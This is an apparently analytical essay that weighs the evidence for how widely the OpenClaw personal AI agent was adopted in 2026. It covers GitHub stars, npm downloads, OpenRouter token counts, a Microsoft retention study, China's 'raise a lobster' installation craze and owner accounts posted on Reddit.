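| Active users | An account does something within a set period | A loose definition of "active" | Regular use |
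| Return after a set time | Someone who tried the product uses it again | A short waiting period | Retention |

### Stars

On March 3, OpenClaw reached 250,829 stars and passed React, a widely used library for building web pages, according to *ASTELD*. About a week earlier, it had passed the Linux kernel, which had 218,000 stars. Star rankings don't show how widely software is used, since Linux runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone.

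Starring a project takes one click, works as a bookmark and doesn't require installing anything. People can remove a star, but few do, so the total keeps rising long after interest has faded. The number of new stars per day is a better measure of current interest.

The Openclaw Newsletter gave OpenClaw's star total in late February, and the security company Snyk gave it on its page for the OpenClaw package in mid-April. *State of OpenClaw 2026* (2026), from ClawSpiral, a small site that follows the project, put the total at 374,000 in late May. The figure for August is a weekly rate instead of a total. *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026; roughly, "The father of the lobster, trapped inside the lobster"), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports about 800 new stars a week in the fortnight before version 2.0.

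| Date in 2026 | Total stars | New stars per day since the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 25 | 226,887 | | Openclaw Newsletter |
| March 3 | 250,829 | about 4,000 | *ASTELD* |
| March 24 | 335,000 | about 4,000 | *ASTELD* |
| About April 13 | 353,842 | about 940 | Snyk |
| May 24 | 374,000 | about 490 | ClawSpiral |
| Late August | | about 115 (two-week average) | Huxiu |

Huxiu describes a steeper fall, but its starting figure, an average of 5,900 stars a day in February and March, looks too high. At that rate, the project would have gained about 348,000 stars in those two months, more than its whole total in late March, and Roytburg reports that it already had 145,000 by early February. Starting from 4,000 a day, the rate still fell by a factor of about 35, instead of about 50.

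Huxiu, citing the research firm Feifan, reports that visits also fell, from a peak of about 28.8 million to 14.2 million in April, and to below 10 million just before version 2.0.

Stars are a poor measure of how many people use a program, so the collapse in the rate of new stars doesn't show that people abandoned OpenClaw. An account can star a project only once, and most programmers who were going to star OpenClaw had probably done so by April. A program with a million contented users and no news coverage would gain few stars.

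Reporting a bug or submitting a change to the code takes more effort than starring a project, and usually means that someone has tried the program. In a talk quoted by The AI Corner, a technology newsletter, Steinberger said that more than 18,000 people had done one or the other in eight months, and that almost 3,000 had code in the project. The larger figure is about 5 percent of the number of stars. This gives a sense of how much smaller the active group was, but it doesn't show how many people who starred the project became users, because many users never report a bug.

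Most of OpenClaw's earlier contributors appear not to have worked on version 2.0, the largest release in the project's history. Huxiu counts 933 contributors to that release, of whom 569 were new to the project and 364 had contributed before. If between 2,400 and 3,000 people had contributed by then, 12 to 15 percent of them returned. Low return rates are normal in open-source projects, where many people fix one problem that affects them and then leave.

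AI also complicates these counts. Steinberger complained in August that some contributors used automated systems to send in hundreds of AI-written changes at a time. He said he thought of these as "prompt requests" rather than pull requests, the usual name for proposed code changes.

### Downloads

Most people install OpenClaw from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, which counts how often computers download each package. Accounts of OpenClaw's count conflict. Huxiu wrote on September 1 that weekly downloads had peaked above 1.5 million in mid-March and had long since fallen back to their level before the craze. Steinberger, in the talk quoted by The AI Corner, said they had reached a low of about 835,000 a week in May and then, after people declared the project dead in June, rose to 4.7 million, "the highest ever".

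Copies of npm's counter on other sites settle most of this. Snyk showed 1,598,993 downloads a week in mid-April. That figure is a moving average, which smooths out individual weeks, but it fits Huxiu's account of March. DepScope showed 3,064,463 a week for the same package around June 19. Downloads in June were therefore about twice as high as in March, so March wasn't the peak. DepScope's figure doesn't confirm Steinberger's 4.7 million, but it makes it believable.

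Huxiu could still be right that downloads had fallen by the end of August, but its comparison with the level before the craze is odd, because the OpenClaw package has almost no download record from that period. DepScope dates the package's first release to January 29, when the project took the name OpenClaw, and the surge had begun by then.

In Steinberger's numbers, the record set in the June recovery was about three times the March peak and about 5.6 times the May low. The AI Corner made a different mistake with these numbers, reporting that the recovery reached five times the old peak.

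These download counts don't show how many people use OpenClaw, because every update fetches the package again. According to Huxiu, OpenClaw had 106 stable releases in the 230 days before releases paused in July, or about 3.2 a week. If 100,000 owners installed every release, they would produce about 320,000 downloads a week without any new users.

Then the releases stopped for nearly seven weeks while the developers prepared version 2.0. During the pause, the same 100,000 owners would have produced no update downloads, even if they all used the agent daily. The release schedule alone would be enough reason to expect a fall in downloads in August. Frequent releases may also have contributed to the earlier rise. Snyk listed 78 published versions in mid-April and DepScope listed 219 in mid-June, an increase of about two versions a day, including test versions.

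Automated builds add far more downloads. Software companies often test their code on servers that start from a clean machine every time a programmer changes something, and each clean machine downloads its packages again. A single misconfigured build system can therefore generate more downloads than a large number of users. *npm downloads*, by Amplifying, a company that tracks coding agents, reports that daily downloads of OpenAI's Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million in the week from April 30 to May 6, then dropped straight back. Amplifying attributes the jump to automated traffic around a release.

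OpenClaw's record week could include traffic of this kind. The rise probably lasted longer than a few unusual days, since DepScope recorded 3.06 million downloads in a separate reading from the 4.7 million record. Neither figure shows who or what was downloading.

Download counts can also miss users. In late April, Anthropic began recommending other ways to install Claude Code, and its weekly npm downloads fell from about 13 million to 8 million. Amplifying attributes the drop to a change in how people installed the program and sees no sign that fewer people used it. OpenClaw could also be installed through Homebrew, a Mac package manager, but the Openclaw Newsletter counted only 3,284 Homebrew installs in the 30 days to late February. npm therefore probably accounts for nearly all OpenClaw installations, at least in the early months.

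The download counts show at most that a great many machines fetched OpenClaw, that downloads dipped in May and that they then rose well past their previous high. They are decent evidence that people kept trying OpenClaw for the first time after the press lost interest, but they can't distinguish new users from existing users installing updates.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

Tokens come closer to measuring activity than stars or downloads do, because installing an agent is free but running one uses tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use. The best public source of token counts is OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many companies' models through one account. Its *App & Agent Rankings* list apps by how many tokens they send and receive through the service.

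OpenClaw was first in the rankings on March 23, with 671 billion tokens. Hermes Agent, the open-source rival from Nous Research, had 12.6 billion. By November 24, OpenClaw's count had fallen 27 percent to 488 billion, Hermes's had risen to 1.75 trillion, and their combined total had more than tripled. A supporter of personal agents could read this as people moving to a better product in a growing market.

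The ranking figures appear to cover only one day each. The March page also gave OpenClaw's total for the week, 4.97 trillion tokens, which is 7.4 times its ranking figure of 671 billion. In November, Hermes's total over a longer period, 52.9 trillion, was 30 times its ranking figure. In *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?*, Smith also describes the ranking as a daily view and records the figures for a third day, May 26.

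| Day in 2026 | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 23 | 671 billion | 12.6 billion | 684 billion |
| May 26 | 154 billion | 629 billion | 783 billion |
| November 24 | 488 billion | 1,750 billion | 2,238 billion |

Between March and May, OpenClaw's usage fell by 517 billion tokens a day while Hermes's rose by 616 billion, so the total barely moved. This looks like users switching from one to the other. Between May and November, usage of both agents roughly tripled, which looks more like growth in the whole category. OpenClaw's usage fell by more than three-quarters and then recovered much of the loss, but without the May row it would appear to have slipped only a little.

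Longer totals suggest a gentler fall than single-day figures, which can mislead. OpenClaw's token total, apparently over a month, fell about 54 percent, from 13.7 trillion in late March to 6.25 trillion in late May. Steinberger's weekly download figures also hit their low in May. Because the two measures have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it likely that people used OpenClaw less that spring. The star counts show the decline but not the recovery. Steinberger blames Anthropic, which in April stopped letting people run OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions.

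OpenRouter itself was growing quickly, which makes any app on it look more successful. Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026), an analyst's estimate, puts the whole service at 1 trillion tokens a day in February and more than 3 trillion in May. Much of that growth may have come by the end of March. Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026) lists one model from the Chinese company Xiaomi at 4.65 trillion tokens a week and Xiaomi's share of traffic at 22.3 percent. If that model made up nearly all of Xiaomi's traffic, the service was handling about 3 trillion tokens a day by then. By these rough figures, OpenClaw and Hermes together accounted for about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in both March and May. If the service tripled again by November, the two agents only kept pace with it.

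OpenRouter's data also covers only part of what these agents do. Its rankings include public apps that opt in to tracking and leave out hidden and private ones. The data also omits owners who connect OpenClaw directly to OpenAI or run a model at home. If one of them later switches to OpenRouter, the count rises even though the agent's use hasn't changed.

Token counts are also hard to compare between apps. OpenRouter adds up the tokens a model reads and writes, using each model company's own way of dividing text, so the same email can be a different number of tokens in two models. OpenRouter warns against comparing apps directly when their traffic goes through different providers. These differences could make it unclear which of two apps with similar counts is used more, but they can't explain a change from 12.6 billion to 1.75 trillion tokens.

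### Why tokens are not people

The agent loop makes token counts grow much faster than the work done, because OpenClaw sends the accumulated conversation again at every step. Suppose the first prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *A* more. Over *n* calls, if OpenClaw doesn't shorten the conversation, the model reads

*nP* + *A* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

If an agent's first prompt is 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, a task that takes 20 calls uses 390,000 input tokens. A task that takes 40 calls uses 1.18 million, about three times as many for twice the steps. The extra steps might be useful work, or the agent might be repeatedly failing at the same command. Smith points out that the token total doesn't show which, and cites research on coding agents in which using more tokens didn't reliably improve accuracy.

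Agents that run on timers use tokens even when nobody is asking for anything. An agent that checks for news every half hour makes at least 48 calls a day. If each call sends 10,000 tokens, an idle agent uses 480,000 tokens a day, and about a million idle agents would account for OpenClaw's entire token count on November 24.

A few very heavy users could produce the same number. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) cites a Fortune report about a Meta employee who used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 9.4 billion a day. That person was using Meta's internal tools, not OpenClaw through OpenRouter, but 52 people using tokens at that rate would match OpenClaw's 488 billion a day. In principle, a million neglected machines could also produce that total. The real number of users is surely somewhere in between, but the token count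 alone doesn't narrow the range much.

Free models also weaken the link between token counts and payment. Companies sometimes offer a new model on OpenRouter at no charge to attract testers. Digital Applied reports that a free preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus drew 1.1 trillion tokens a week, or about 157 billion a day, slightly more than OpenClaw's total on May 26. Agents can use many free tokens because an owner can leave one running all night. A large count on a free model is evidence of curiosity and perhaps of regular use, but it is little evidence of what anyone would pay.

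Even a large bill may not show what the user would be willing to pay personally. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw creator spent $10 million on AI tokens last month* (2026), summarizing an InfoWorld report, describes Steinberger's token use in the autumn. He was by then an OpenAI employee using OpenAI's models, and he admitted that "not all of that is useful".

### Counts of users and companies

A count of users would avoid many of these problems, and companies that run hosted agents have one. Every user of Meta's agent Muse has to go through Meta, so the company could say that Muse gained more than 500,000 users in its first week, as reported in ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026). OpenClaw users run it on their own machines with whatever model they choose, so no single company can count them all. Security researchers can scan the internet for copies that owners have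 left exposed, but these scans miss the copies that owners have secured.

Counting what the agent produces doesn't measure adoption either. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* explains that OpenClaw acts under its owner's identity, so it leaves no public output that Amplifying can trace to it. For example, an email the agent sends from its owner's account appears to come from the owner.

People have filled the gap by counting downloads as users. The AI Corner says in its account of Steinberger's talk that 4.7 million *people* downloaded the program in one week, but his figure was for downloads. Summify's *Peter Steinberger* lists the talk, hosted by the startup investor Y Combinator, under the title "What Happens When 4.7 Million People Let It Cook". If each owner updated three times a week, 4.7 million downloads would need only about 1.5 million machines, and fewer still if build servers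 made some of the downloads.

OpenClaw is also said to have 3 million monthly users, but there is no explanation of how they were counted. The number may be a garbled version of the 3.06 million weekly downloads from June, though this is a guess. Amplifying, which collects such numbers for dozens of agents, listed "No sourced business metric" for OpenClaw in August. The figure could be right, but it is too poorly sourced to support an argument.

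The claim that OpenClaw has no customers among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, has no clear origin either. Even if it is true, those companies may still use OpenClaw, because the software is free and an employee can install it without telling the company. The available reports do show the project still trying to win over businesses. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, by Osawa and Drew, describes volunteers deciding whether to turn an experimental project into a tool that companies can rely on. ClawSpiral reported in May that the chipmaker NVIDIA had released an early version of NemoClaw, a more secure variant for cautious corporate IT departments. In November the foundation's chief architect was still "wooing the enterprise", according to an interview headline in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026). None of these sources gives the number of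 companies that use OpenClaw, and we could infer little about individual owners from a low number.

There is no public retention figure for OpenClaw, but Steinberger said he had stopped using it himself during the difficult months.

### Who tries a tool and who keeps using it

Microsoft has the kind of data that OpenClaw lacks. In early 2026 it gave its engineers GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, and it knew which engineers could use the tool, who opened it and on which days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues at Microsoft used these records from January 5 to April 29 to study first use and retention separately. They left out engineers with access to Claude Code so that everyone in this part of the study faced the same choice.

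They counted an engineer as retained if the engineer used the tool on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with the first use, or about half the working days in that period. They estimated how the odds of trying the tool and of being retained varied with an engineer's coworkers, habits and position, adjusting for differences between weeks and between divisions of the company.

| Compared with engineers who had none | Odds of trying the tool | Odds of staying |
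|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of colleagues under the same senior manager used it | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| Used Copilot in a code editor on 60 or more days in the previous 13 weeks | +83% | 12% to 15% lower |
| Submitted two or more code changes a week before the rollout | +34% | +31% |

Odds are close to probabilities for rare events. If 1 percent of engineers without such colleagues tried the tool in a given week, a 216 percent increase in the odds would raise that to about 3 percent.

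Colleagues mattered far more for trying the tool than for staying with it. Engineers who already used Copilot in their code editor (third row) were much more likely to try the new tool but somewhat less likely to keep it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that they had a familiar alternative to return to. Already writing more code was one of the few things that raised the odds of trying the tool and of keeping it by a similar amount, presumably because it gives engineers more occasions to use a coding agent.

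OpenClaw's early audience resembled the people in the third row. Many already used Claude Code or ChatGPT and heard about OpenClaw through demonstrations and friends. If they behaved like Microsoft's engineers, many would have rushed to try it, and a good number would then have gone back to familiar tools. The spring dip fits that pattern, although Anthropic's change of policy explains it equally well. The people who stayed would be those with a steady supply of suitable tasks, not necessarily those who were most excited in January.

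The study has weaknesses even as an account of Microsoft. Similar engineers tend to work together, so colleagues may adopt a tool at the same time without influencing one another. The retention threshold of 5 days out of 14 is somewhat arbitrary, though the researchers also ran the model with 3 and 7 days. Two weeks is also a short period, since someone could use a tool on 5 days just because it is new, and an agent that its owner drops after a month would pass this test. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, which the researchers acknowledge may have shaped their work.

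They also examined whether output stayed higher with continued use. Engineers who adopted Copilot CLI or Claude Code in the first week of January completed about 24 percent more code changes than a statistical model predicted they would have without the tools (95 percent interval, 14.5 to 33.7 percent). The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, but the drop could be chance. As expected, the same method showed no clear effect when the researchers used a false start date in October, before the rollout. More code changes don't necessarily mean better software, and people who expected to benefit may have adopted first. Still, four months of higher output is hard to explain as a novelty effect.

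Microsoft paid for the tokens, approved the tool and had people on hand who knew how to use it. Its engineers write code all day, so they had plenty of suitable tasks. An OpenClaw owner pays the bill, repairs the program when it breaks, decides how much access to risk and has to think of something for it to do. These differences should all make owners more likely to quit, so retention at Microsoft probably overstates retention among OpenClaw owners. But an owner who keeps using OpenClaw despite these difficulties shows stronger demand than an engineer whose employer pays for the tool and supports it.

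An employer can also make people stop using a tool they want to keep. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would discontinue Claude Code licenses for most engineers and told them to move to its own Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their analysis before the announcement because engineers forced to switch would have looked like enthusiastic new adopters of Copilot CLI.

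## The installation craze in China

Microsoft paid for its engineers to use agents and helped them get started. In March 2026, Chinese technology companies did much the same for the general public, with engineers installing OpenClaw for people who brought a laptop. The crowds this drew are the most vivid evidence that people outside the software industry wanted a personal agent, but that evidence is easy to misread because someone other than the user was often paying.

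### Raising lobsters

Chinese users called installing and training an agent "raising a lobster", after OpenClaw's mascot. Weijin Research's *China is Devouring OpenClaw Raw* describes how Chinese cloud companies published setup guides during the Lunar New Year holiday in February. On the afternoon of Friday, March 6, nearly 1,000 people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen. Gordon's *‘Raise a lobster’* (2026) reports that engineers from Tencent's cloud unit set up the program for students, retirees and office workers. CNBC's *Lobster buffet* (2026) puts the crowd in the "hundreds" and adds that the engineers were installing OpenClaw on Tencent Cloud, the company's server rental service.

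Hundreds more queued at Baidu's Beijing headquarters the following week (Taipei Times, 2026). At another Baidu event, on March 17, an employee told a smart device to order coffee, and an OpenClaw agent placed the order through the McDonald's app. The order took almost two minutes to be ready for payment, according to Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026).

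People who missed the free events could pay for help. The retailer JD.com sold remote installation by Lenovo's support staff for 399 yuan ($58). Freelancers charged about 300 yuan for remote help and 500 yuan for a home visit, though some asked for 1,000, according to City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China, Sparks US$36,000 Installation Boom*. One Beijing customer paid 499 yuan for a visit that included links to GitHub and the office app Feishu, plus a month of model use. The installer had no technical background and had started offering the service after seeing other people's advertisements.

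One seller claimed to have earned 260,000 yuan within days. At 500 yuan a visit, that would take 520 visits, so the seller had help, charged far more, or exaggerated to attract customers. The trade was real, though, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* describes a Beijing programmer whose side job grew within weeks to 7,000 orders and more than 100 employees.

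By mid-March, Gordon found that engineers were also charging to uninstall the program. In an April column in the Taipei Times, Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the installers had moved on to removing OpenClaw and recovering files it had accidentally deleted. Neither writer gives the number of removals, so their accounts don't show what share of installations were removed.

### Who gained from an installation

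OpenClaw is free, but running it requires a machine that stays on and access to an AI model. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) quotes the technology blogger Yuan Guoxing, who put the rent for a basic cloud server at 50 to 200 yuan a month. A cheap Chinese model added 30 to 80 yuan, which he said was barely enough to keep the agent running.

If all 1,000 people in the Tencent queue had rented such a server, they would have paid the company at most 200,000 yuan a month. That is so little for a company of Tencent's size that the rent alone hardly explains the event. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026) lists other motives: tying customers to one company's cloud, collecting training data and preparing for the next contest between platforms. Xiong, in *Raising Claws*, calls it a "portal war", in which each company wanted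 to own the app where people first encountered an agent.

Most of the large companies soon had their own version. The China Securities Journal (2026) names nine companies with lobster products or installation services, and the table lists six of them.

| Company | Its version | How it made setup easier | What else the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | QClaw, WorkBuddy | Users give instructions through WeChat | Cloud servers |
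| ByteDance | ArkClaw | Runs in a web browser | Cloud servers, Feishu |
| Alibaba | JVS Claw | Runs on a phone | Cloud servers, Qwen models |
| Zhipu | AutoClaw | One-click installation with over 50 skills | Tokens |
| MiniMax | MaxClaw | One-click setup | Tokens |
| Moonshot | Kimi Claw | One-click setup | Tokens |

The companies that sell tokens gained most visibly. Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) reports that running two tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 cents) on a Chinese model and $9 on an overseas one. That gap of more than 60 times looks extreme. The Council on Foreign Relations cites OpenRouter estimates that Chinese models cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones. Either gap is large enough to lead a new owner to choose a Chinese model. After months of price cuts across the industry, Zhipu raised the token price of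 its OpenClaw model by 20 percent in mid-March. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model earned more in 20 days than the company did in all of 2025, according to China Innovation Watch.

These sales are weaker evidence about Chinese households than they appear, because they include sales to foreign users, who may choose Chinese models for their low price. MiniMax earned more than 70 percent of its 2025 revenue abroad. Share prices are even weaker evidence. In March, investors valued MiniMax at about $49 billion, some 620 times its revenue for the previous year.

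### Local subsidies and central warnings

Local governments joined in a day after the Tencent event. On March 7, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published a draft of ten measures to support OpenClaw and "one-person companies", businesses in which a founder relies on AI instead of employees. The Longgang District Government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (2026) (roughly, "Measures to support OpenClaw and one-person companies in Longgang") was a consultation text with the start date left blank. Under the draft:

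- Platforms that install OpenClaw for free could receive a subsidy.
- Developers who contribute important code, or publish skills for local industries, could receive up to 2 million yuan.
- A company that buys or builds an OpenClaw system could recover up to 40 percent of the cost, to a limit of 2 million yuan a year.
- Buyers of a "lobster box", a storage device with an agent ready to run, would get 30 percent off.
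- Young one-person companies could receive up to 10 million yuan of investment.

Under the draft, the 10 million yuan is an equity investment, so a public fund would own part of the company. Gordon, however, describes it as a grant.

Other places made similar offers. The China Securities Journal reports that Hefei's high-tech zone promised vouchers worth up to 10 million yuan for computing, 2 million for models and 1 million for training text. Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district set up a 50 million yuan fund. Wuxi's high-tech zone offered up to 5 million yuan for projects in manufacturing. In another part of Shenzhen, the Qianhai Authority's *前海OPC社区配套支持措施* (roughly, "Supporting measures for Qianhai's one-person-company community") included up to three months' free use of a platform with OpenClaw already set up.

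The subsidies were mostly for companies and developers. The crowd gathered at Tencent before the Longgang draft, so the subsidies could not have drawn it, and a retiree who wanted help with email could claim little of the money. But they could distort the evidence of demand from businesses. With a 40 percent subsidy, a company pays 600,000 yuan for a system that costs 1 million, so its purchase shows only that the system is worth at least 600,000 yuan to it.

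Longgang's stated reason, in *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026), was to attract AI developers and solo founders from around the world. The national "AI+" policy also called for AI adoption in every sector, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that local governments competed to show their support for priority technologies.

The central government was worried about security. Bloomberg's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported on March 11 that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. According to the longer text in ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), some notices only required approval before use, while some employees could not install it even on personal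 phones that used the office network. One person said the ban covered the families of military personnel.

All of this came from unnamed people, and Parashuraman (2026) wrote in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Eight days later, Reuters itself reported that a growing number of agencies, brokerages and universities were banning staff from installing OpenClaw.

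The stated reason was security, since an agent that can read private data and send messages out could expose an office computer to attack. An official vulnerability database published safety guidelines, and the central bank issued a warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Ordinary users also complained, and The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* credits a backlash from "lobster victims" with pushing regulators to act.

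Li Hongxue, who works in data security at a finance company, told Reuters that the local offers and central warnings felt "contradictory". But they mostly applied to different people, since the warnings covered state employees and their office machines, while the subsidies went to private companies. Rui Ma, who founded the newsletter Tech Buzz China, said Beijing wanted fast commercial use that stayed "legible, secure and politically manageable". In May, three national bodies published guidance that encouraged the safe use of agents and described nineteen settings for it, which suggests they did not want to stop that use.

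### The decline, and who counted the lobsters

By summer the craze was over. iFeng's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026; roughly, "Perhaps the hottest AI product ever, OpenClaw's popularity is almost zero") reported in July that search interest had plunged in April and almost vanished since. It relied on Google Trends, an odd measure of Chinese interest because mainland China blocks Google. More usefully, it attributed the decline to OpenClaw being hard to install and maintain, and to Chinese companies releasing agents that came with their own models and needed no setup.

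Huxiu gives a similar account and adds that, before version 2.0, owners had to re-explain their circumstances to the agent every few days, when its context overflowed. At the end of August, version 2.0 made installation much simpler, but by then large Chinese companies were selling office agents for less than OpenClaw cost to run.

On September 1, Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, also blamed the difficult setup and the token bills, and reported that the United States now had more OpenClaw instances (running copies of the program) than China. Capelouto does not say who counted them, which matters given the earlier counts.

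Security companies produce these figures by scanning the internet for computers that respond the way OpenClaw does. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes one of these scans. SecurityScorecard, which published *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, produces the best-known comparison of the two countries and updates it every 15 minutes on a public dashboard. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* gives a third count alongside an advertisement for a service that secures agents.

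| Date in 2026 | Who counted | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | Second | First | Over 21,000 |
| Mid-March | SecurityScorecard | 85,000 | 48,900 | |
| March 31 | Censys | | | 63,070 |
| About June | fanweixiao | 345,097 | 151,562 | 605,904 |
| September 1 | Not named | Fewer | More | |

In late March, Censys confirmed fewer instances worldwide than SecurityScorecard had counted in China alone two weeks earlier. The companies evidently have different rules for what to include, so a September figure from one can't be compared with a March figure from another.

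The scans also miss secured copies. As longform.social points out, an owner who closes one network port drops out of the count even though the agent keeps running. Censys notes that many owners hide their agents behind a relay service, and that the ranking of countries partly reflects where cloud companies have their servers. This probably inflated China's lead in March, because an agent on a rented server has a public address and is easy to leave exposed, while one on a Mac mini in an American apartment usually sits behind a home router, where scans miss it.

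In the June row, China has more than twice as many visible instances as the United States, even though interest had collapsed two months earlier. Some of these were probably forgotten servers, since an agent stays online until someone switches it off or stops paying for it.

The September reversal is reasonable evidence that fewer people in China were running an exposed copy of OpenClaw. It is much weaker evidence that they had stopped wanting an agent, because some owners may have followed the official advice and closed their ports, and others may have moved to QClaw or ArkClaw, which a scan for OpenClaw might not recognize.

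### From queues to enthusiasm

The argument from the queues is roughly that people gave up an afternoon to get OpenClaw, so they wanted it, and that they wanted it because they had work for it to do. It also holds that they were typical of a much larger public, and that people who want something that much will keep using it when the free help ends.

People who line up for something probably want it, but the length of the line is a bad measure of demand. Anyone could download OpenClaw at home, so the people outside Tencent were waiting for an engineer's help. Thorbecke takes the lines as proof that ordinary people could not manage the program alone. One-click installation would have eliminated the line and perhaps brought in more users.

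It is less clear whether they had work for it. Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker, had a task in mind. He told Reuters he hoped an agent would organize his knowledge of the industry better than a chatbot could. Bai Yiyun, at the same event, wanted a side business for her retirement and hoped the agent would turn out to be good for something. She knew of people who used OpenClaw to pick stocks or buy lottery tickets, but didn't know if it brought them "any real profits".

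The main rival explanation is fear of missing out. Huang Rongsheng, a Baidu engineer, said that OpenClaw had taken over the parents' group chats for his daughter's primary school class. Yuan, the blogger, wrote that people who installed OpenClaw feared they could not afford it, while people who didn't feared falling behind. Steinberger told Bloomberg that at many Chinese companies "you might get fired if you don't use OpenClaw". Jaylen He, whose startup Violoop sells a rival device, believes people have long wanted a personal assistant, but he also described a community that doesn't "want to be left behind".

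More than 600 million people in China use generative AI, according to a government report cited in NBC News' *In China, a rush to 'raise lobsters' quickly leads to second thoughts*. A crowd of a thousand outside a technology company in a technology city is almost no evidence about the rest. Spending is better evidence of demand. The shopping site Tmall reported that computer sales rose 40 percent in March as people bought separate machines for their agents, and a Mac mini cost at least 4,300 yuan. Tech Buzz China (2026) also cites spending in *The Hundred Shrimp War*, arguing that when people pay a stranger a day's wage to install free software, "the demand is clearly real".

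The demand was real when customers paid for installation, but they paid before finding out what the agent could do, so the fee measures what they expected. Somebody who fears being left behind will pay it as readily as somebody with forty invoices to sort. The person with invoices should keep using the agent longer, because the invoices keep coming after the group chat has moved on and the fear has faded. Interest collapsed quickly and a market for removals appeared within weeks, which suggests that fear and curiosity accounted for a large share of the installations. High bills and broken setups would also have driven away people with a good use for an agent.

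The free events have a reasonable defense. Few people can tell in advance what they would do with an agent, so they need an easy way to try one, and a trial that began with a free plush lobster can still lead to a useful habit. Xiong describes Shi Qingquan, a twelve-year-old who set up OpenClaw in 45 minutes and built a timer app with it in five, and Zhu Lianxing, an entrepreneur in his fifties who kept four agents working around the clock. A user named Gao told the Taipei Times that he considered his "lobster" family and had spent hours a day on it since January.

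A Rednote post titled "Goodbye OpenClaw" complained that ordinary people spent tens or hundreds of yuan on tokens and might end up with "a pile of useless data". Yuan found that OpenClaw took so much time to adjust that he was working for it.

Gao's hours could support either side, since an assistant that takes hours a day may be a hobby or a burden. Shi's timer is impressive for a child, but phones already have timers. The most convincing use is more mundane and comes from Tech Buzz China, which describes small business owners whose agents checked supplier prices overnight on 1688, a wholesale site, and updated purchase orders before the workday began. The job recurs every night, someone used to do it by hand, and the owner can tell whether the agent saved money. However, Tech Buzz China doesn't name the owners or say how many there were. Weijin Research thought most uses by ordinary people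 fell well short of this, because users still had to finish the task themselves.

Tencent and ByteDance probably have better evidence, because they run hosted versions and can see how many people who started using OpenClaw in March were still giving it tasks in September.

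## What users gained, paid and put up with

Outsiders can't see those records, so the best evidence of what happened after installation is what owners wrote about it. They generally liked what the agent did for them but disliked what it took to keep it running.

### What owners wrote on Reddit

The largest study of their accounts is by Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. They collected 1,100,308 Reddit posts and comments from January 31 to April 26, 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its earlier names. A language model threw out everything except first-person accounts of using the program or trying to. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then picked one passage from each remaining post and recorded:

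- which of 21 values was at stake for the writer, such as affordability, privacy or dependability
- which of 18 parts of the agent the passage concerned
- whether the passage described the value as met
- which of nine kinds of consequence the writer reported, if any.

One user found the agent too expensive to run, complaining of "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day".

This left 73,093 coded accounts, about 7 percent of the original collection, of which 44,767 reported a consequence. The agent met the writer's concern in 54.6 percent of all coded accounts. The rate depended heavily on the kind of consequence, and the table shows six of the nine kinds.

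| Consequence the writer reported | Posts | Concern met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| How well the task turned out | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Staying with the agent, leaving or switching | 4,973 | 56.3% |
| Cost in money, tokens and quotas | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Effort of watching and checking | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Some topics attract complaints whatever the writer cares about, so Ma and colleagues also calculated the rate expected from each group's mix of topics. The actual rate was 77.3 percent for posts about the agent acting on the user's behalf, 17 points above the expected rate, and 46.9 percent for posts about whether it worked dependably, almost 10 points below. Users who described the benefit mostly wrote about saving time and seldom about getting better work than they would have done themselves.

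Whatever else they cared about, users disliked approval requests in the middle of a job, especially for something they had already approved. They were content to set a rule beforehand or read a log afterwards. One user ran OpenClaw on a machine with no screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorize each step.

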